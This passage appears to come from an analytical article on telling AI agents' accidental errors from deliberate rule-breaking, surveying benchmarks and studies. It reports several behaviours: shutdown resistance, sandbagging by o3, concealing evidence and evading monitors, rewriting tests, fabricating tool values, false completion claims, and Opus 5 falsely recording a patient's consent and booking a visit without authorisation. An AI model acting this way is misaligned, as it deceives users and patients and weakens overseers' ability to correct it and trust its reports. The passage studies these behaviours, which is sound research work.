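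AI judges struggle to identify unsafe steps even when they don't have to judge intent. At deciding whether a run contained an unsafe step, the best model scored 80.3 out of 100, fairly close to the human score of 91.0, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When models had to locate the faulty step to within three steps and also name its type, the best score was 36.7, half the human score of 73.2. A judge that confuses these types is unlikely to judge intent reliably, since intent is harder to see.

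### Clarifying, removing the incentive, reading, looking for concealment

To find out why an agent did something, an investigator usually has to change the conditions and watch what happens. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it. This looks like sabotage but could be confusion or an ordinary mistake, and the developer would have to respond differently in each case. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a conference paper on the same problem, offers six environments in which investigators can practise. It argues that behaviour alone does not establish that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

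One test is to make the instruction clearer and see whether the behaviour stops. The best-studied case is an environment from Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour. A model works on a series of simple problems and learns that its machine is about to shut down. Some models disable the shutdown mechanism and carry on, which looks a lot like self-preservation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models and reports this behaviour in Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others.

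Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reached a different conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company's interpretability team read the model's reasoning and found that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting. OpenAI's reasoning models, by contrast, resisted less but still often disabled the shutdown script when Palisade Research told them that allowing the shutdown came before any other instruction. The two groups used different wording, which may explain some of the difference.

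Giving the model a clearer instruction does not settle whether its deviation was deliberate. If the behaviour stops, the model may still have understood the first instruction. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that Gemini recognised that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, but did not find that reason strong enough to override a firmer order. A firmer, more prominent instruction would also prevent an ordinary lapse. If the behaviour persists, that is stronger evidence of a deliberate deviation, but a model that handles long prompts badly might overlook the clearer instruction too.

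An investigator can also change what the agent stands to gain. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh and colleagues studied a case in which OpenAI's model o3 underperformed on a test after reading documentation about how the results would affect its deployment. They first leaned towards confusion about what the user wanted as the explanation. In the discussion that followed, participants removed the deployment stakes from the prompt and documentation, and drew opposite conclusions from the results. One co-author then regretted the wording of the original conclusion and called the case for confusion "far from conclusive".

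This test is hard to interpret because a model learns about the stakes from text, and any change to the text can also change what the model thinks the user wants. If a new line in the documentation tells models to ignore the consequences, an agent may take it as an order to do its best and perform well. The investigator then can't tell whether it performed well because she removed the incentive or because she clarified the instruction.

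The reasoning an agent writes before it acts is more direct evidence, especially if it includes the rule and a plan to get round it. But the stated reason may not be what caused the action. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which models blackmail people and found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often they did so. The same post describes work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often treated test environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences. Such an agent knowingly departs from its instructions but believes that nobody minds. Reason might well have classed this as a mistake about the situation.

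Explanations that a model gives afterwards are much weaker evidence of intent. Suppose an investigator gives o3 another model's transcript, says it is o3's own, and gets back a page of deceptive reasoning. One of Singh's co-authors points out that this page would have nothing to do with what o3 thought during its own run.

Concealment seems the best sign that an agent knew it was breaking a rule, because an agent that broke it by mistake would have no reason to hide it. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, which is hard to explain as a slip. A false report alone is weaker evidence, since agents also claim success after misreading a tool's output. Many deliberate deviations aren't hidden, including those of the railway shunters in Reason's example. Nineteen of METR's 44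 incidents lacked either overreach or deception, so a search for cover-ups would probably miss some of the deliberate ones.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so visibly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would notice worse behaviour. METR credits OpenAI in part for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would give the model a reason to hide its intentions. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to evade detection. A fall in rejected tool calls doesn't raise this concern, because an agent gains nothing by hiding a malformed call.

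### Repeating the run

If an agent misses a button because of a slip, it will probably hit the button on another try, whereas an agent with a plan should follow it again. Investigators can therefore repeat a run many times and see whether the error recurs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measure. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

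Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

For coding tasks, the study recorded which of a project's tests each run passed. Suppose an agent passes a particular test in a fraction *p* of its runs, with a pass counting as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is *p*, so the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). They add up to 1 − *p*, the failure rate. Incoherence is the variance divided by this sum, so for a single test it equals *p*, the pass rate.

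Four invented agents show what this can and can't detect:

| What the agent does | Pass rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Misspells a variable in one run out of ten | 90% | 90% |
| Misunderstands the requirement in every run | 0% | 0% |
| Knowingly skips a tedious requirement in one run out of ten | 90% | 90% |
| Cheats in every run and passes the test | 100% | undefined, as there is no error |

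The measure separates occasional errors from constant ones, but it gives the careless agent and the disobedient agent in this table the same score. It makes the agent that misunderstands the requirement look more deliberate than either. It also misses cheating that always works, as does a study of failed runs.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions need longer reasoning, they also compared runs on the same question. Errors in runs longer than the median were markedly more incoherent than errors in shorter runs, though the two groups were about equally accurate. Hägele and colleagues call the effect of length their most robust finding.

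*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the scatter in answers may come from the questions rather than the models, because a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while longer arguments can lead to any of them. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't rule this out, because it controls for the question's difficulty but not for how many answers a long argument can support.

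The results by model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors on a general-knowledge test. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a function's minimum. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seem to learn the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably. These experiments don't compare successive generations of agents, and the commercial models date from 2025.

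From these results, Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure can't support this. RobertM argues that the small networks had high bias because they weren't able to follow the procedure, not because they had a wrong goal. RobertM adds that because incoherence is a ratio, a superhuman system that almost never errs could score as highly incoherent, while a rock would score as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. In a reply, the paper's side agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for safety, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name.

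Repeating a run is still useful, but it can't always distinguish a slip from a deliberate deviation. An error that occurs in one run out of thirty is unlikely to come from a fixed false belief, though it may come from an agent that breaks a rule only when the opportunity arises. An error that recurs across runs can come from ignorance, as when models kept writing Python-style conditions in Cangjie.

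### Errors that training rewards

Some errors that look like incompetence may be learned preferences. The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* compares two military drones that each shoot a child. One aims badly, while the other aims well but shoots a child in a hat because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats. The essay puts many familiar AI errors in the second group. It argues that models make up facts because training rewards lucky guesses but not admitting ignorance, and that coding agents rewrite tests because training rewarded them for making tests pass. Greater ability would not remove errors of this kind, since a better drone of the second type would hit more people in hats.

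Investigators can check case by case whether an error is a slip or a deliberate deviation. A model that lacks an ability or some knowledge should improve when it gets information or a better view of the problem. A model that has the ability but learned in training to do something else should be able to act correctly without new information once the conditions change.

Evidence on execution errors supports both explanations. GPT-5 wrote far more Cangjie code that compiled once it had a short syntax reference, so much of the problem was that it didn't know the syntax. OS-Atlas found more of its targets when it took a second look at a cropped screenshot, which suggests that its perception was limited. The invented fields in Pi's edit calls look more like a learned habit, because the model had the schema and followed it in fresh requests. Ronacher suspects that the model picked up the habit while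 training in a harness that tolerated such errors.

That example is also a problem for the bias and variance method. In the session that Ronacher continued, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. If each rejected call counts as an error and each accepted one as a success, the incoherence is 80%, which would suggest random accidents even though the cause may be systematic. Hägele and colleagues allow for this by splitting bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible on their tasks, but worry that it would dominate wherever the training objective is poorly specified.

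A learned habit is still not a deliberate deviation. One reader of the essay asks why its definition of misalignment would not cover any departure from ideal behaviour, including an ordinary software bug. The objection is fair, and it helps to ask whether the agent could have acted correctly and, separately, whether it recognised the rule it broke. An error is a violation in Reason's sense only if the answer to both is yes. Opus 4.8 could have left out the invented fields, but nothing in Ronacher's report suggests that it noticed the schema and decided to ignore it.

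### Rare deviations and false alarms

As with rare slips, even a good judge's flags are mostly false alarms if deliberate deviations are rare. Suppose an agent has 1,000 failures, 20 of them deliberate, and an AI judge catches 80% of the deliberate ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 16 deliberate deviations and 49 other failures, so only 16 of its 65 flags are right. An evaluator who reported all 65 as deliberate would overstate the number more than threefold and still miss four real cases.

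The same judge gives very different results when the number of innocent runs changes.

| What the judge reads | Deliberate deviations | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 failures by an older model | 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 200 failures by a newer model | 20 | 16 | 9 | 64% |
| 4,000 successful runs by the older model | 40 | 32 | 198 | 14% |

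Between the first two rows, slips and mistakes fall from 980 to 180, while deliberate deviations stay at 20. The judge's flags drop from 65 to 25 only because the newer model makes fewer slips and mistakes, but the drop could be mistaken for a large decline in deliberate rule-breaking. In the third row, the judge finds 32 deliberate deviations that a study of only failed runs would miss, but people would have to read 230 runs to pick them out.

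A second test can reduce the false alarms. If investigators rerun the older model's 65 flagged failures with clarified instructions, and this test has the same error rates as the judge but errs independently, about 13 deliberate cases and 2 or 3 innocent ones would remain flagged. Roughly 84% of the remaining flags would be right, but 7 of the 20 deliberate cases would be missed. The weakest assumption is that the errors are independent. If the second test is another AI judge reading the same written reasoning, both judges will tend to get the same runs wrong. Rerunning the agent under a changed prompt gives more independent evidence, but an agent that breaks the rule in one run out of ten will usually follow it in the rerun whatever the prompt, so the investigator needs many reruns of each flagged case, with and without the change.

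## What the remaining failures consist of

In the 2024 SWE-agent results, most failures already had causes other than loops of failing edits. Later studies describe these other failures in more detail. Their categories overlap, so one study could count a failed run as a wrong solution while another counts it as poor checking.

### Wrong solutions in the right place

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, measured how far coding agents got before they went wrong. They collected 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses and compared each run with the reference patch, the known correct fix. A program then sorted the failed runs by asking these questions in order:

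1. Did the agent open at least half of the files that the reference patch changes? If not, the failure is one of "search".
2. Did it see at least half of the functions that the patch changes? If not, it is a "read" failure.
3. Did it change at least half of those functions? If not, it is an "edit target" failure.
4. If the agent passed all three tests, it worked in the right place but wrote a wrong patch. Kim and colleagues call this an "edit quality" failure.

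The table shows results with SWE-agent. SWE-bench Verified uses only Python projects, while PolyBench Verified has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The second column compares the number of failures the program could classify with the number implied by each model's solve rate.

| Model | Failures sorted, SWE-bench Verified | Right place, wrong patch: SWE-bench Verified | Right place, wrong patch: PolyBench Verified |
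|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 163 of 170 | 68.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 162 of 198 | 69.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 187 of 194 | 66.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 231 of 237 | 66.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 249 of 275 | 64.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 362 of 426 | 37.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 253 of 434 | 45.5% | 0.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger models reached the right code in about two thirds of their failures. A separate test also suggests that finding the code was not their main problem. In that test, the harness told GPT-5 that a file was relevant whenever it opened one that the reference patch changes. Its solve rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, which is 23 more tasks out of the 170 it had failed.

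On PolyBench, by contrast, GPT-5's most common failure, at 41.3%, was to open the right files without looking at the right functions. The most common failure also depends on the harness. With only a command line, both Qwen3-Coder models failed most often at finding the code, much as Mistral did when Fan and colleagues took away its ready-made tools. So the two-thirds figure applies to capable models with good tools on Python projects, and it may not hold for other codebases.

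The program also left out runs in which the agent stopped before it produced any readable edits or observations. That removed only 7 of GPT-5's failures but 181 of Qwen3-8B's. Those runs could easily include ones where the agent couldn't get an edit into a file, so the weaker models' figures may leave out many execution errors.

Kim and colleagues went on to sort the 914 failures on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had reached the right place. They used a rule based on how much of the agent's text matched the reference patch and how often it edited the file:

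- In 302 (33.0%), the agent wrote the wrong logic, for example a condition in the wrong place or a call to the wrong function.
- In 161 (17.6%), the agent edited the wrong function in the right file. These runs are in the sample because an agent has to change only half of the right functions to pass the third test.
- In 266 (29.1%), it tried to edit the right file at least three times, and none of those edits survived in the final patch.
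- In 97 (10.6%), it wrote something close to the correct fix and later overwrote or damaged it.
- In the remaining 88, it left the fix incomplete or made no real edit.

The third and fourth groups make up what the paper calls "coherence collapse". In five of the 97 runs, the agent wrote exactly the reference fix and then destroyed it. Kim and colleagues submitted those five intermediate versions, and all passed the tests.

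Wrong logic is a mistake in Reason's sense, because the agent wrote the code it meant to write. Coherence collapse is harder to classify. An agent might overwrite a correct fix because it misread a failing test (a mistake), lost track of its earlier work (a lapse) or made a later edit incorrectly (a slip). The rule compares texts and doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so it can't distinguish these causes. It also counts attempted edits, so some of the 266 runs may contain failing edits of the kind SWE-agent used to reject.

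Repeated edits that don't survive are more common in long runs, which is consistent with agents losing context. But agents ruined a nearly correct fix about as often in short runs as in long ones, so a long history is unlikely to be the main cause of that failure.

A second author applied the same rule to 100 failures. With only three categories (coherence collapse, wrong logic and everything else), the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.80. As with AdaMAST's lists, this is evidence that the labeling is consistent, but not that the categories correspond to the real causes.

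### Checks that miss the error

In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a method for generating tasks to train terminal agents and analyse why such agents fail. They ran each model twice on every task in Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.4 then labelled each failed run with whichever of nine kinds of failure was most responsible.

The examples below all come from CLI-Universe-32B, a small model that Hua and colleagues trained. The last column applies Reason's terms, which don't appear in the paper.

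| Label | Class | Example | Closest kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the specification | Execution | The task named an output file, but the agent's program treated the path as a folder | Lapse, since an early draft had it right |
| Step repetition | Execution | The agent made the same web request 165 times, even after its reasoning proposed another site | Slip |
| Unaware of termination | Execution | The system stopped every command after 120 seconds, and the agent kept requesting more time, up to 20 hours | Mistake |
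| Context loss | Coherence | The agent looked up the same address at least four times and fixed the same missing function twice | Lapse |
| Derailment | Coherence | The agent spent all ten turns studying chess moves and never started the file it had to write | Mistake or lapse |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | Coherence | The agent planned to work backwards through a cipher but kept writing code that searched forwards | Slip |
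| Premature termination | Verification | The agent's checking script crashed, and it noted the reason but declared the task complete without a rerun | Possibly deliberate |
| No or incorrect verification | Verification | The program had to handle a keyboard interrupt, but the agent tested only a timeout | Mistake |
| Weak verification | Verification | The agent checked 4 of the 11 required properties | Mistake, or possibly deliberate |

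Verification was the largest class for all four leading models, at 47% to 60% of their failures. Claude Opus 4.6 usually ran a check that was too shallow (36% of its failures) and less often skipped the check or tested the wrong thing (20%). GPT-5.3-Codex more often skipped the check or tested the wrong thing (47%) than ran one that was too shallow (10%). "Execution" accounted for 16% of Opus 4.6's failures, 23% of GPT-5.3-Codex's, and 28% to 31% for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For CLI-Universe-32B it was 44%, and about half of that was step repetition.

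The 16% for "execution" includes mistakes such as the agent's wrong theory about the 120-second limit, so it isn't the share of clumsy errors that remain in a strong model. None of the nine labels is for malformed calls or failed edits. A failure's label can also leave out malformed calls that occurred. In the weak-verification example, the agent tried to run more checks at the end, but its commands had JSON errors and never ran. A count of malformed calls would have included them, but the judge gave the failure a single label, for poor checking.

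The list also has no label for a wrong solution. In the premature-termination example, the agent had to update the owner of a library book but wrote the new value into the field for the book's number, and the error remained through five versions of the program. The judge blamed the agent for stopping too soon, but the run failed because the code was wrong. A proper check would only have given the agent a chance to notice. Many of the runs that Kim and colleagues would call a wrong patch in the right place could end up under "verification" here. The high share for verification therefore shows that strong models often submit wrong work without catching it, but not that their solutions were otherwise sound.

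The failure counts are also small. Each model ran the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice, for 178 runs. Opus 4.5 solved 57.8% of the tasks in the paper's main comparison. If Opus 4.6 did about as well, it failed about 75 runs, and 16% of those is 12 runs. The 95% interval for that 16% is about 9% to 26%, so Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex may not differ in this class. Hua and colleagues don't report comparing the judge's labels with human ones.

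### Stopping early and claiming to have finished

A check doesn't help an agent that stops before the work is done. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested this in 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, of patient advocacy, which means helping a patient get care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. In a typical case, the agent has to find out which plan pays for a new walker, get a prescription and arrange the delivery. It can take up to 150 actions and ends the case itself with a final summary. A program checks whether the agent reached every required outcome and followed the rules, such as getting the patient's consent before sharing records.

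The 14 models include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than any model in the two studies of coding and terminal agents. They do not include GPT-6 Astra. Each model attempted every case three times, for 1,974 runs. In 1,053 of them, the agent missed at least one required outcome. The agent chose to end the case in 744 of these (71%) and ran out of actions in 219. Most agents that stopped early had done part of the work. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 46 actions on average, and none of its 87 incomplete runs reached the action limit.

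Some agents also claimed success when they had failed. Reviewers who didn't know the model or the result read the final summaries and found 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete. Of these, 233 (32%) were false. When Claude Opus 5 claimed completion, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately on the labels (a kappa of 0.48), and other reviewers settled the disagreements, so the 717 is less certain than the counts the program produced.

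Most of the false claims could be honest mistakes. The agent sees a short description of the case but not the list of required outcomes, so it may overlook a step and believe it has finished. The labels record only what each summary claimed, not whether the agent knew that work remained, so they can't show which of the 233 were deceptive.

In a BABA-Bench experiment relevant to execution errors, Vasudevan and colleagues reran two models with a complete, valid plan for each case.

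| Model | Passed without the plan | Passed with the plan | Runs that still failed with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8% | 91.5% | 12 of 141 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 44.0% | 97.2% | 4 of 141 |

To pass, a run had to reach every outcome without breaking a rule. The plan for one of the harder cases has 27 steps, so slips in even a few percent of steps would have ruined many runs. When the agents knew what to do, they nearly always did it, so most of their earlier failures must have been what Reason calls mistakes, in which the agent didn't find the right course of action.

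The harness made execution easier than it would be elsewhere, though. After every action, it gave the agent an updated file of the facts the agent had found, which protects against forgetting. Agents wrote their requests to the other parties in ordinary language, and another model translated these into operations. When that model could not interpret a request, Vasudevan and colleagues treated this as an infrastructure fault and repeated the run, so the results may leave out some unclear requests by the agent.

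### Breaking rules on the way to success

Of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule. Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but about a third of those runs broke at least one rule.

In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Opus 5 asked him for permission to contact his doctor's office, and he agreed. On the consent form, it then ticked a box stating that he had reviewed when the permission would end and how to revoke it, although it had never raised either point with him. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic without his authorisation and told the clinic that his consent covered the visit. All sixteen runs that reached all the outcomes in this case contained a false authorisation on the same form.

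When a model broke a permission rule in a case, it usually did so again in at least one of its other two attempts, so these breaches don't look like slips. Runs with a breach also took six more steps on average than clean runs by the same model on the same case, so the breaches don't look like shortcuts to save effort either.

Ignorance of the rule explains only some of the permission breaches. The harness offers the agents a guide to consent, which they read in 76% of runs. Breaches occurred in 29% of the runs where the agent had read the guide and 39% of those where it had not. The agents chose whether to read it, so the guide may not have caused the difference. An agent that has read that it needs consent may still breach the rule by mistake, believing that the consent it has is broad enough. The ticked box is closer to a deliberate deviation, since the form stated what the patient was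 supposed to have reviewed. The benchmark's program records only the breach, so it can't show whether the agent made a mistake or broke the rule deliberately.

### Ignored results and invented values

An agent can also go wrong after a tool has done what it asked. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, covering finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each tool returned a value that contradicted what a model might remember, so the answer showed whether the model had used the result. A rule-based program and two AI judges labeled each answer by majority vote. The table gives shares of all 750 questions for eight of the models.

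| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
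| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Skipping the tool was by far the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Newer Qwen models ignored fewer tool results than older ones of similar size, but Qwen3.6-27B skipped the tool more often than Qwen2.5-32B.

An agent that answers from memory because it trusts its memory has made a mistake. But "skipped" means only that the model produced no valid call that the harness could run, so malformed calls get the same label. Soni left two other models out of the table because they wrote answers that resembled tool calls but made no clean call, which suggests that this does happen. Each response also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which a model that reasons at length could have reached before making its call. The 12% to 29% is therefore a mixture, and the published rates don't show how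 many of the skipped calls were failed attempts.

Soni also tested for unnecessary tool calls, using 250 further questions that needed no tool. The two Llama 3.1 models called tools on 78% and 98% of these questions, and no other model did so on more than 2%. GPT-5's unnecessary calls in WildToolBench seem to arise in longer conversations rather than on simple questions.

Ignoring a result may sometimes be deliberate. Soni's poster on the benchmark breaks the rate down by field, using only the rule-based labels. The median model ignored 12.24% of results in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. The finance questions are about figures such as share prices, where a model may have memorized a specific number and reject a very different one from the tool. Using its own number is then a mistake about which source to trust, or possibly a case of deliberately disobeying the instruction to use the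 tool. Soni doesn't claim to know where a model's wrong value came from.

Sometimes the value an agent needs does not exist. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by hand, 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. In one of four recurring patterns, agents replaced something missing with a plausible alternative. In an invented example, an agent that finds no customer called "Northwind Ltd" reports the figures for "Northwind Trading" without mentioning the change. Agents also guessed how a database was organised when they could have looked, and were misled by distracting data. The fourth pattern, which Roig calls fragile execution under load, includes malformed tool calls and endless loops.

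The three models were Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2025, and they ran without extended reasoning. Roig derived the categories from the runs, so the study is better suited to finding patterns than to measuring how common they are. An agent that replaces a missing item is making a mistake if it thinks the user meant the substitute, but it is deceiving the user if it knows the item is missing and hides this. The finished answer may look the same in both cases.

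Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, came closer to separating these explanations. They forced a model to call a tool for a specific value, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never returned a usable one. Their main analysis covers 688 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. They label a response dishonest if the model presents a value the result can't support, or declines but gives a false reason.

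Overall, 14.1% of the responses were labeled dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on how the tool failed. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error or a timeout. When the tool reported success, the rate was 45.3% if it returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value and 23.3% if it returned garbled text. The model seems to have taken the "ok" status to mean that it had an answer to pass on, which would make these responses mistaken rather than dishonest.

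Sethi and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded. Dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. The sentence gave the model no new information about the data, so the dishonest responses are unlikely to have come from an inability to tell that the result was unusable. But the sentence could have helped whether the model had failed to check the result or had noticed the failure and answered anyway.
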